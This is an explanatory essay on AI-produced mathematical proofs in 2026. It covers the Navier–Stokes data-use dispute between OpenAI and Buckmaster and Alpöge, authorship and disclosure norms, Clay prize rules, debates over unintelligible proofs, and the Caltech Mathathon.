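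OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it, and that nobody accessed their data to solve the problem. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told reporters that no people or AI systems had searched user data for this purpose, according to TNW's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*. But OpenAI also said it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had improved its models, though it thought this unlikely.

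The denial and the admission are consistent because they concern different uses of a draft. An agent that looks up a draft reads it while working on the problem, whereas training happens earlier and adjusts the model's weights. A draft used in training could make the model more likely to suggest a certain approach, even if nobody at the company had read it and no agent could retrieve it. Removing the authors' names from the data protects their identities but leaves the mathematics in place.

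By default, OpenAI doesn't train on data from its business products or its programming interface (API). It may train on personal ChatGPT and Codex sessions unless the user opts out. Whether its policy allowed training on the drafts therefore depends on which accounts the two men used and the settings on those accounts.

When OpenAI disclosed that the new model had been in training since 28 August, Buckmaster concluded that the company had used training data from after his and Alpöge's breakthrough. He asked: "Is it ethical to use customer's data to try to scoop their customer?" His conclusion doesn't follow from the date, because a training run that starts in late August can use data collected months earlier. But the date doesn't rule out that OpenAI used the pair's data either, because their project went back about a year, and OpenAI kept training the model during the effort and moved its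 agents to a newer version.

When Alpöge began reading OpenAI's proof, he wrote that it looked more like an unpublished proof he and Buckmaster had than like the Euler proof they had published. OpenAI's argument that the published proofs differ doesn't apply to the unpublished one, which may have been among the Codex drafts. But this was a first impression, posted on the day OpenAI's proof came out, and he did not accuse OpenAI of using the drafts. There is no public evidence that it did.

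### What would settle it

The easiest evidence to check is the type and settings of the pair's own Codex accounts. If OpenAI excludes that type of account from training, or if the pair had opted out, the suspicion about training would depend on whether OpenAI follows its own rules. If the sessions were eligible, someone would have to examine the training data. Searching it by name would fail because OpenAI removes names, but the pair could give an independent auditor distinctive passages from their drafts to search for. Finding one would show that the drafts went into training. Finding none would be weaker evidence that they didn't, since data "derived from" the pair's usage might be a summary or a rating that doesn't contain the original words.

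Checking the charge about timing requires different records. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts. Publishing the dated prompts and the agents' messages would show whether anyone had suggested a smooth force or layered flows before the agents came up with them. Messages among OpenAI's staff from the first days of September would show what they had heard about the pair's method. The prompts and agents' messages would also answer an objection in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay by an anonymous Belgian researcher. It objects that OpenAI's manuscript names only the company as its author, so readers can't tell who contributed the strategy and what the agents did.

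A close comparison of the proofs could also help if it revealed an unusual technique or an error that appears in the private drafts but in no published paper. Running an older model on the same problem would be less useful, because it might fail only because it was weaker, and the attempt could cost millions of dollars.

We can judge what both sides owe to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa without any of these records. Buckmaster credited them with the basic idea and wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. OpenAI's 166-page paper discusses their research, but the company's announcement, which is what most people read, names neither of them. OpenAI did the same with the non-sofic group in August. Fefferman called the two Spanish mathematicians the heroes of the story. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that he was very happy for Buckmaster, though "it would have been nice to do this ourselves".

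## Who is the author of an AI-assisted theorem, and who can win the prize?

OpenAI signed its Navier–Stokes paper with the company's name alone. Readers normally use the list of authors to find out who thought of a strategy or who will repair a mistake, but this list is little help. The working group behind the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) counts both credit and responsibility among the values of the discipline, writing that authors "take credit for their discovery and assume responsibility for their correctness".

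### Credit and answerability

Credit affects who gets jobs, grants and prizes. Answerability is the duty to explain an argument when somebody doubts it, and to correct or withdraw it when it fails. Thomas Hales accepted that duty throughout the sixteen years between announcing his proof of the Kepler conjecture and completing a formal proof.

Until recently, the people who earned credit for a result could nearly always take responsibility for its correctness, because finding a proof usually meant understanding it. Language models now let people obtain proofs they don't understand. Liam Price got a solution to Erdős problem 1196 from ChatGPT but could not check it. Tao and others who co-wrote the resulting paper could, so they can take responsibility for it even though none of the paper's authors came up with the idea.

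Two papers on quantum cryptography raise a different problem. Scientific American reports that Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, and two professors in California submitted separate proofs of the same result on the same day. Both papers credited OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. When two groups make a discovery independently, mathematicians share the credit because each group had the idea for itself. Here each group can still answer for its own paper, but both got the idea from the same model, and a third group that asked the right question might have got it too.

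Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, an advisory body for journals, which holds that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, reaches the same conclusion about systems that do research on their own. On this view, scientists who use these systems must oversee them, disclose accurately what they contributed, and answer the questions that follow.

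A model can answer questions about a paper. GPT-6 Astra helped Dana Moshkovitz understand the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture when the text did not. But a model has no reputation to lose, and its owner can retire it. A formal proof makes the lack of a responsible author less serious, since nobody has to vouch for a theorem that several kernels have accepted. Somebody still has to take responsibility for the missing citations and for any lemma in the written paper that Lean hasn't checked.

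### Signing as a company, or as Claude

The unit-distance paper of May 2026 also lists only OpenAI as its author. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that Sébastien Bubeck objected when an earlier post there named the OpenAI researchers who prompted the model and checked the proof. He said that the result was an achievement of the whole company, and that it was wrong to single out the people at the end of the process. The blogger agreed in this case but expected harder cases to come.

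Bubeck has a point, because the people who built the model contributed more to the proof than the person who typed the prompt. But large physics experiments have the same difficulty, and their papers list thousands of names. A company's name gives readers someone to hold responsible, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, as an answerable author should. But readers can't learn from a company's name which person understands the argument, or whether anyone does.

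Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). That may describe the source of the ideas more accurately, but Claude cannot withdraw a paper, so Anthropic or whoever ran the model would have to do it. Levent Alpöge took a middle course with the Riemann hypothesis, announcing the proof himself as work done with Claude. He explained that he had steered the search towards the right setting before Claude far outpaced him.

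Publishers' rules bar Claude from signing a paper but do not bar the company. In January 2023 arXiv told authors not to list generative AI tools as authors and to report any significant use of them. It added that everyone who signs a paper is fully responsible for its contents, whatever tool produced them. Springer Nature, which publishes *Inventiones Mathematicae* and many other mathematics journals, adopted a similar rule that month. These rules were written when the usual worry was chatbots writing bad prose. They assume that a person who signs a paper can take responsibility for it, and Price's case shows that this may no longer be true.

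### How many papers disclose AI help?

Abrishami's count for Epoch AI, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share of mathematics preprints on arXiv acknowledging AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. In 6 per cent, the authors credited AI with a substantial research contribution. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed a contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine. If the two counts are comparable, the share doubled in about three months.

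Such figures count statements in papers, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise comes from more mathematicians using AI and how much from more of those users admitting it. The Leiden Declaration, which asks for disclosure, came out between April and August and may account for part of the rise. The figures also miss everyone who used AI and didn't mention it. Machine-written prose is often recognisable, but if a mathematician takes an idea from a chatbot and writes it up, readers can't tell from the paper.

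In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) describes going through by hand every new submission in classical analysis and in representation theory from 14 to 18 September, noting whether it had a statement about AI and what the statement was. He did this partly so that he could write politely to a set of authors about their responsibility to report their methods.

The content of an AI disclosure matters as much as its presence. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences should urgently require detailed disclosures, and that authors should treat them as part of the research. He opens the essay with his own, which states that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find cases of computers in mathematical research, search for legal precedents, recall words he could only define, and help with the bibliography, and that he wrote all the text himself. Readers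 can tell from this which parts to double-check, whereas "we used AI tools" could mean anything from a spelling check to the whole proof.

A detailed statement would especially help referees. AI-written proofs tend to give the least justification at the hardest step, so a referee who knows that a model wrote the central lemma can start there. But authors have a reason to be vague if they expect referees to think less of a paper for using AI, and a journal has no reliable way to catch them.

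### The Leiden Declaration

The Declaration grew out of a conference at the Lorentz Center in Leiden in September 2025. About sixty people attended, including philosophers, historians and social scientists as well as mathematicians and computer scientists. Over the next eight months, a working group of sixteen convened by Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology wrote the text, which appeared on 2 June 2026. The group's members include Michael Harris of Columbia and Bartosz Naskręcki, who later made the online atlas of the Riemann proof. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the text, and its vice president, Ulrike Tillmann, wrote that mathematics should always remain "a profoundly human endeavour". More than 2,600 people have signed the Declaration.

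The working group names five threats. AI produces arguments that look correct but aren't, including formalisations whose code doesn't mean the same thing as the prose. Models return ideas without citing the people who had them, and companies have trained models on papers in breach of copyright or under licences that weren't written with AI in mind. Universities may start to reward the use of AI for its own sake, which would hurt mathematicians who lack access to it or refuse to use it. Companies announce results in press releases before specialists can evaluate them. Finally, mathematicians may work on problems that suit machines instead of problems they think are deep.

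The longest list of recommendations, with eleven items, is for mathematicians themselves. It includes these:

- They should include a section in each paper that discloses the tools and computing they used.
- They alone remain responsible for correctness and for complete citations, whatever a machine contributed.
- They should not give credit to automated systems.
- They should actively look for the sources of an AI-generated idea, and state in the paper if they cannot find them.
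- They should consider whether a result is worth delaying so as to avoid a tool whose maker doesn't share these values.

The group wants professional societies to lead on publishing policy. For results from automated systems, journals might require a human description of the central argument, a formal proof, or outside review before submission. The group also wants the societies to insist on peer-reviewed publication and draft model licences that protect authors. The text is inconsistent on training data. It rules out training without consent but then asks for contracts that let authors opt out, which would allow training on the work of anyone who doesn't opt out.

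The group thinks governments should strengthen authors' legal protections, regulate the AI industry, pay for public computing, and consult mathematicians instead of relying on press releases. The section on companies is the weakest. The group concedes that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions, and asks only that collaborations with industry meet the standards mathematicians expect of each other and leave employees free to criticise company policy.

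The International Mathematical Union is the only institution on the Declaration's list of endorsements, so no AI company appears there. Companies' conduct since June matches some of its requests better than others:

| Request | Practice |
|---|---|
| Credit and responsibility belong to humans | OpenAI signs as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude |
| Publish in peer-reviewed outlets | OpenAI put its 722 manuscripts on GitHub |
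| Disclose the use of AI | OpenAI published prompts for ten of its October results |
| Provide formal proofs where feasible | Both companies publish Lean code, though most of OpenAI's October papers had no formal proof of the main result |
| Credit earlier work | OpenAI's August and September announcements omitted people whose work its papers discuss |

The companies have done best on formal proofs, where the request matches what they already want. The working group points out that automatic checking of formal proofs gives companies an almost unlimited source of feedback for training.

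### Objections to human-only authorship

Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever* finds little consensus among mathematicians about who should get credit when a machine contributes to a discovery. Several refused to sign the Declaration because of its clause on authorship, as they believe an AI system that has produced a valid proof should sometimes be named as its author. Timothy Gowers also objects to reserving authorship for humans.

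Harris, a member of the working group, replies in *mathematics is not rational really* that the clause is political, in Aristotle's sense of a view about the common good, and that the technology industry's vision of mathematics without mathematicians is political too. In *Quick clarification on authorship* he repeats that the group did not deduce the clause from a universal concept of an author. OpenAI had addressed the same question in its August announcement of ten results, on the day he finished the earlier post.

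This answer is candid, but it is also an admission that the clause won't persuade anyone who doesn't share the group's aims. The argument from answerability is stronger because it doesn't depend on whether a machine can be creative. Someone can accept that a model had the idea and still want a person to be responsible for the paper. The two quantum cryptography papers do both by listing human authors and plainly acknowledging what the model found.

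That solution works less well when no person contributed an idea. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, and an employee named as the author of one of those papers would be taking credit for typing the prompt. The Declaration says that AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result but does not replace it. On that view, part of the credit would belong to the mathematicians whose papers the model learned from, but usually nobody can identify them.

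In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford makes a broader criticism of recent statements and petitions, without naming any. He also fears for mathematicians' jobs, but thinks people often confuse that fear with the purpose of research. He thinks the goal is to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether the discoveries come from people, AI or both. The Declaration is open to this criticism where it defends mathematicians' control over their field, but not where it demands citations and disclosure, which benefit readers regardless of who made the discovery.

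### The million-dollar prize

For the Clay Mathematics Institute, the question of authorship has a price, because two of its million-dollar Millennium prizes now depend on work that AI systems did much of. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a text its directors approved in 2018, it can award a prize only if four conditions hold:

- A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute has published the solution.
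- At least two years have passed since then.
- Mathematicians around the world generally accept the solution.
- It answers the questions in the official description of the problem.

The Institute then decides whether to appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, to examine the solution. It can relax the requirements for the publication if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct.

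Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't yet meet the first condition, because he released Lean code and a short note but no written proof. If a journal published a full account today, the Institute could not award the prize before December 2028. If he submitted one in 2027 and it took nearly eight years to publish, as Hales's paper on the Kepler conjecture did, the earliest date would be around 2037.

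Grigori Perelman never sent his proof of the Poincaré conjecture to a journal. He posted it online in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians wrote and published the detailed accounts. The Institute still awarded him the prize in 2010, under earlier rules, but he turned it down. Someone other than Alpöge might likewise write the account of the Riemann proof that mathematicians come to accept.

General acceptance may be the harder condition to meet. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof within a day, and the rules let the Clay Mathematics Institute consider any evidence of consensus. But the Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) describes an "arduous" journey still ahead to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". It acknowledges that the Institute wrote the rules when computers and formal verification were far less developed,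 but maintains that the principles of correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding" still hold. A machine check alone therefore seems unlikely to be enough. The Institute has not announced any change to the rules.

The rules don't mention AI. They allow an award to one person, or to several solvers "or their heirs". Lawyers often count a company as a person, so this wording doesn't plainly exclude OpenAI, but the mention of heirs suggests that the drafters had humans in mind. Claude could hardly qualify. The Institute could treat Claude as a tool and give Alpöge the whole prize, or it could decide that he hadn't contributed enough.

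Earlier authors might also have a claim to the prize. The Institute promises to pay special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on insights published before it, and it may include their authors in the award. For Navier–Stokes, the obvious candidates are Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, because both sides of the September dispute built on their layered flows. For the Riemann hypothesis, the list could be very long, because the proof uses so much of modern number theory.

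The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI has announced it will not claim the Navier–Stokes prize. The Institute could in principle consider the proof anyway, because it refuses direct submissions and watches the literature itself. Whether OpenAI sends the paper to a refereed journal matters more than the announcement. Alpöge and Buckmaster's November proof, which needs no external force, also answers the official question, so the Institute may have to choose between two solutions or divide the money.

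If it cannot decide who deserves the credit, it may award nothing, and will reconsider only if new information appears and another two years pass. It doesn't have to explain its decision to the people it considers, and it keeps records of its deliberations closed for fifty years unless its directors and scientific advisers agree to release them.

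## Is a correct proof that nobody understands a gain for mathematics?

Mathematicians can use a theorem without understanding its proof, although the Clay Mathematics Institute wants human understanding before it awards a Millennium prize. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast way to test whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee its answers only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis was true. Eric Bach later showed, under the same assumption, that a 300-digit number needs fewer than a million repetitions of Miller's calculation. Alpöge's proof covers the L-functions they needed, so the guarantee now holds even if nobody can explain why the hypothesis is true. The practical gain is small, because programmers already use a version of the test with random choices that almost never fails. But the proofs of many other theorems also relied on assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and that assumption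 is no longer needed.

A proof that nobody understands gives people no ideas to use on other problems. Mathematicians disagree about how serious that is, and argued about it publicly in September 2026.

### The medallists' argument

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal issued a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September. Tao was the most surprising signatory, because he had been optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*).

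The medallists' argument has four steps:

- The primary goal of mathematics is "conceptual understanding and insight". Solving problems is a tool for reaching that goal and a proxy for measuring progress towards it.
- Until now, the solution of a famous problem brought new ideas with it. Other mathematicians discussed and simplified these ideas, sometimes for decades, until students could learn them from a textbook.
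- AI companies solve such problems quickly and announce the answers in a rush, without a proper write-up or full citations. Mass-producing true-or-false answers in this way could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas.
- Working on problems also trains people. Supervisors often choose a student's problem for the skills it will build, and a machine that supplies the answer doesn't build them.

They conclude that the companies harm mathematics by pushing to solve problems as a benchmark. They do not ask for a ban, and they accept that AI could improve mathematical understanding.

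The medallists call a solution "a certain sign" of new insights, which overstates the historical link. Lander and Parkin refuted Euler's conjecture by computer search in a two-sentence paper, and the proof of the four-colour theorem struck Ian Stewart as a coincidence. But these were exceptions. Before computers, nobody could write a long correct proof without grasping most of the ideas in it, so a solved problem was a good proxy for understanding. AI has weakened this link but not broken it, since number theorists and geometers did learn something from the unit-distance counterexample.

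The medallists give no evidence about training, but Timothy Gowers supplies an example while explaining why he did not sign. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about eleven. He started with cubes and looked at the gaps between them:

| Row | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 0, 1, 8, 27, 64 |
| Gaps between the cubes | 1, 7, 19, 37 |
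| Gaps between those gaps | 6, 12, 18 |
| Gaps once more | 6, 6 |

He discovered that taking the gaps between successive nth powers, then the gaps between those gaps, and so on, always leads to n! repeated forever (3! is 6). This did not prove Fermat's theorem, but it helped him understand the topic much better when his teachers reached it. A child who asks a chatbot whether two cubes can add up to a cube will learn the answer but may never look at the gaps between cubes.

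### Why others disagreed

Gowers agrees that thinking about a problem is valuable even for people who fail to solve it, but he objects to the medallists' claim that understanding is the primary goal. He places mathematicians on a spectrum, from those who value understanding mainly as a means to solving problems to those who value problems mainly as a means to understanding. He thinks the field has benefited from having both kinds, and he doesn't want to tell a large share of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament is wrong. He discloses that OpenAI has given him early and free access to its models but has never paid him.

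If Gowers is right, the medallists have described the aim of some mathematicians as the aim of mathematics. But his reply does not make an incomprehensible proof more attractive, because problem-solvers need understanding to solve the next problem, and most of them would rather have found the solution themselves.

In his reply in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works on AI at Google DeepMind, accepts that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding. But he argues that what counts as understanding has changed repeatedly, as mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbols, then to numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. He adds that they routinely rely on theorems whose proofs they haven't digested, and he sees building on a machine-checked proof as a continuation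 of these practices. He compares hard problems to finding a ship's longitude, which was once a great scientific challenge and now takes a satellite receiver and no expertise.

Nguyen is right about relying on undigested theorems, as the test for primes shows. The longitude comparison is weaker. A sailor wants to know the ship's position, and the receiver gives it, but people who need mathematics often don't know which question to ask. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that the question outsiders ask mathematicians is seldom the one whose answer would help them most. Finding a better question takes people on both sides who understand the subject, and a list of correct answers doesn't help them find it.

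In Proofs and Prompts, András Juhász of Oxford doubts that the public should care how mathematicians get their results. He imagines cancer researchers who could find a cure within weeks by using AI but prefer years of experiments because they would learn more from them. He likens people who would keep AI away from certain problems to a coachman who insists that the point of travel is the scenery. If mathematical problems matter to the public, he argues, nobody should delay the solutions, and if they don't, mathematicians have to explain why anyone pays them.

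That is a strong argument against banning AI from open problems, which some mathematicians want, but the medallists did not propose a ban. Juhász's case also assumes that the AI produces a "checkable, human-readable proof" whose techniques others can study, so it doesn't cover 17 million lines of uncommented code. The medical comparison also fails for a proof that nobody understands. A drug helps patients even if no doctor knows how it works, whereas few people benefit directly from knowing where the zeros of the zeta function are. Most people will benefit from the proof mainly through what mathematicians do with it next.

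M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich whose reply appeared alongside Nguyen's, agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they blamed the wrong party. He writes that companies were never going to share mathematicians' aims, but that universities and journals have spent decades rewarding people for the number of theorems they prove. He thinks the 25 Fields medallists could have used their influence to change that, and wasted the chance.

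### Must a proof be intelligible?

In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further than the medallists, arguing that a proof nobody can understand isn't a genuine proof. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check without understanding it, from an intelligible proof, which conveys the ideas that make a theorem true in a form that experts can share and build on. In their view, a genuine proof has to be both, so Lean code alone gives an answer to a problem but not a solution.

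Mathematicians can also have the ideas without a complete proof. William Thurston had a great insight about three-dimensional spaces but left the proofs incomplete, so others could not be sure the theorem was true. In 1993, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn warned that work of this kind could block a field instead of inspiring it.

After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, De Toffoli and Duede returned to the subject in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They stress that proofs let people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because a reader can in principle check every step alone.

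The four-colour theorem is a hard case for this view. No person could follow the computer's part of Appel and Haken's proof, so on a strict reading the proof was not intelligible. By that standard it still isn't, since Gonthier's formal proof only confirmed that the calculations are right. That would mean nobody has ever proved the theorem, which few mathematicians would accept. But anyone can understand the plan of the proof, and mathematicians knew in 1976 what the computer was checking and why that would be enough. It seems more reasonable to require only that people understand the plan, and to leave any amount of routine checking to machines. The proof of the four-colour theorem meets that requirement. The Riemann proof did not when Alpöge released his code, but later guides and lectures have begun to make its plan understandable.

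The classification of finite simple groups raises the opposite problem, because people understood each part of the proof but perhaps nobody understood the whole. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one large case still lacked a full proof. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published one only in 2004, in two volumes of about 1,200 pages. For two decades, mathematicians had relied on colleagues' word when they cited a theorem whose proof was incomplete. Anyone with a big enough computer can now check the steps of Axiom's formal proof without relying on anyone's word, though they must still trust the definitions. If a proof is special because it doesn't depend on other people's testimony, Axiom's Lean proof does better than the classification's 15,000 printed pages.

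Another advantage of the printed pages is that each part had somebody who understood it, could explain it, and used the same methods elsewhere. Nguyen cites the classification as a precedent for AI proofs that no one person can fully understand, but an AI-written proof may have parts that nobody has ever understood.

Much of this dispute is about the word "proof". De Toffoli and Duede call OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes a genuine and important contribution, and Nguyen expects that it may take many mathematicians to interpret what AI produces. They agree that the theorems are true and that a readable argument is worth more than an unreadable one. But their definition requires a proof to be intelligible, so the same code could, oddly, go from not being a proof to being part of one when somebody publishes a good explanation. It is simpler to treat intelligibility as a matter of degree.

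### Tao's five stages

Tao does this in the essay based on his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. He starts from the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and keeps finding it inadequate. Counting solutions rewards wrong ones, so somebody must verify them. A verified proof may be unreadable, so somebody must explain it, and other mathematicians must then absorb it. Finally, the field has to give the result "its right proof rather than its first proof" and put it in the textbooks, which Tao calls canonicalisation. Proofs can then be ordered by how far they have got:

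| Stage | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A person or an AI has produced an argument | OpenAI's October papers without Lean proofs |
| Verification | People or machines have confirmed that it is correct | The Riemann proof on the day after its release |
| Exposition | Somebody has explained it clearly | The nine mathematicians' version of the unit-distance proof |
| Acceptance | Other mathematicians have digested it and use it in their own work | Viazovska's sphere-packing proof |
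| Canonicalisation | It is part of the standard theory that students learn | Heawood's theorem that five colours always suffice |

Tao considers canonicalisation the slowest and most valuable stage, and the hardest for AI to speed up. He points out that AI models learned their mathematics from theories that people had already canonicalised.

Cohn had tried for years to find the densest way to pack balls in eight dimensions before Viazovska solved the problem and won a Fields Medal for it. He would have liked to solve it himself, but her solution gave him new problems to work on. He contrasts this with Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous statement about sums of whole numbers. Even if that proof is valid, Cohn writes, it has had little impact because other mathematicians haven't been able to understand it. He calls an impenetrable solution "barely progress at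 all". That is too harsh for machine-checked proofs. Mochizuki's readers neither understand his ideas nor know for certain that the statement is true, whereas the Riemann code provided certainty within a day.

If AI speeds up the early stages, which used to be the slow ones, and the later ones stay slow, Tao expects proofs to pile up in between. AI could help by writing the explanations too, and he thinks it will get considerably better at this, but he warns that prose that is too smooth makes every step look equally easy. When people write up a proof, they tend to leave traces of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down. As a young man, Tao learned how Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through his terse papers.

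He also wants mathematicians to care less about who was first and, as McBurnett quotes him, to give more weight to exposition, refereeing, publication and canonicalisation. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026), who makes popular videos about mathematics, proposes that universities give credit for "motivated explanations", which show how somebody might have thought of an idea. Such an explanation introduces a definition only after showing what problem it solves, and it may start from a simple idea that turns out to be wrong. Sanderson concedes that no equivalent of Lean could check one. He also quotes Gowers, who spent about half his working time for five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a collection of such explanations. Gowers says that he might not have felt free to do it, or even been offered the job, without a Fields Medal.

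Huiberts (2026) argues in *This is normal bad work* that whoever proves a theorem should at least explain what they did and say which steps are new. Journals send papers back to people who don't, and she sees no reason to judge OpenAI's October papers differently. Her rule would slow the companies down, but it would also make the people who gain most from announcing a proof do the work of explaining it.

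### Two broken assumptions in computer science

One AI proof reached the exposition stage quickly. On 5 October 2026, the day before OpenAI's release, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refutes two assumptions that computer scientists had relied on for decades.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to 0. In the sorted list −7, −3, 1, 2, 5, 9, for example, a solution that includes −7 needs two other numbers that add up to 7. The search starts at the two ends of the rest of the list. Since −3 + 9 is 6, which is too small, it moves up from −3 to 1. Then 1 + 9 is 10, which is too big, so it moves down from 9 to 5. Next, 1 + 5 is 6, which is too small, so it moves up from 1 to 2, and 2 + 5 is 7. For a sorted list of n numbers, each search takes at most about n steps, and there are n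 numbers to try, so the method takes about n² steps. The 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could take only n^(2−ε) steps, for any fixed ε above 0.

The all-pairs shortest paths problem, or APSP, is to find the shortest route between every two towns on a map. The standard method takes each town in turn as a possible stopover and checks, for every pair of towns, whether going through it is shorter. With n towns this takes n³ checks, or a billion for 1,000 towns. The APSP hypothesis was that no method could need only n^(3−ε) steps, for any fixed ε > 0. Earlier improvements had saved only factors that grow more slowly than any power of n, which is why the paper's title contains the word "truly".

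Alman and Vassilevska Williams lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. This is useless in practice. Even ignoring constant factors, the new method for 3SUM would halve the number of steps only for lists of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. But researchers had used the hypotheses as assumptions in other results. In 1995, for example, Anka Gajentaan and Mark Overmars showed that a much faster way to find three points on a line, among n points in the plane, would give a much faster way to solve 3SUM. Researchers took this as evidence that finding the three points needs about n² steps. That evidence is gone, but the new 3SUM method doesn't give a faster way to find the points, because the implication holds in only one direction. For APSP, many of the implications hold in both directions. In 2010 Vassilevska Williams and Ryan Williams proved that a faster method for APSP, or for any of several other problems,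 would give a faster method for all of them. One of these problems is finding three towns whose connecting costs add up to less than zero. All of them now have faster methods too.

According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it. To do that, they had to find out which parts it could do without and push its ideas further, so their paper is good evidence that people understood the argument. Readers of the Unique Games paper, which OpenAI released a day later, had to ask another AI model what one of its components was for. Both results concern central questions in the same field, and the main difference was that two specialists had rewritten one of the proofs before readers saw it.

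The case shows that digestion can be quick, but not that it usually will be. Vassilevska Williams had helped build the theory that the proof overturned, and a result this important was sure to get experts' attention. A proof on a minor question may go years without a reader even half as well prepared.

### The Caltech Mathathon

In August 2026, a few students at the California Institute of Technology asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits for a mathematics event, and Anthropic agreed. OpenAI promised the same. The event's website advertised "40 hours, $1M+ AI credits, solve an open problem" (Caltech, 2026). A hundred teams would spend a weekend in October using AI to work on open conjectures, then defend their results before mathematicians, who would judge how well each team understood its work.

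Tasmin Chu, a graduate student at Caltech, drafted the *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026), which attracted thousands of signatures. Its signatories objected that companies treat research mathematics as "an advertising opportunity", and that other mathematicians would spend weeks or months after the weekend checking the output without pay or credit. The original plan tested only the teams' understanding and made no provision for other mathematicians.

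Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) reports that Tao and the Caltech professor Sergei Gukov then got the organisers and their critics talking. Mayla Ward, a graduate student who had signed the letter, suggested that teams look for new proofs of old results. OpenAI dropped its sponsorship, and Anthropic and the organisers agreed to part ways. The trading firm XTX Markets and a nonprofit led by Tao took over the funding. Brian Zhao, one of the organisers, said they had come to see that a team could advance mathematics without settling an open question.

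Zhao began to list proofs that are long and hard to understand. One, by Walter Feit and John Thompson, fills a 1963 issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics* and runs to more than 250 pages. It proves that every finite group with an odd number of members breaks down into simple groups of the most basic kind, an early step towards the classification of finite simple groups. Gonthier and his colleagues finished a formal proof of the theorem in 2012, so nobody doubts that it is true. A shorter or clearer proof would be worth having purely because it would help people understand the theorem better.

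New proofs of old theorems also avoid several of the critics' complaints. No team can beat a doctoral student to a theorem published in 1963, and a company gains little publicity from proving it again. The entries will be harder to judge, though. Lean can confirm that a new proof is valid, and anyone can count its pages, but experts have to read it to decide whether it explains more than the old one.

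The organisers scheduled the new Mathathon for mid-November, with 40 hours of work on a published list of problems. Some teams then have two months to revise and write up their proofs with mentors, so the finished papers are not due until about January 2027. Until then, nobody can say whether the event has produced any better proofs.
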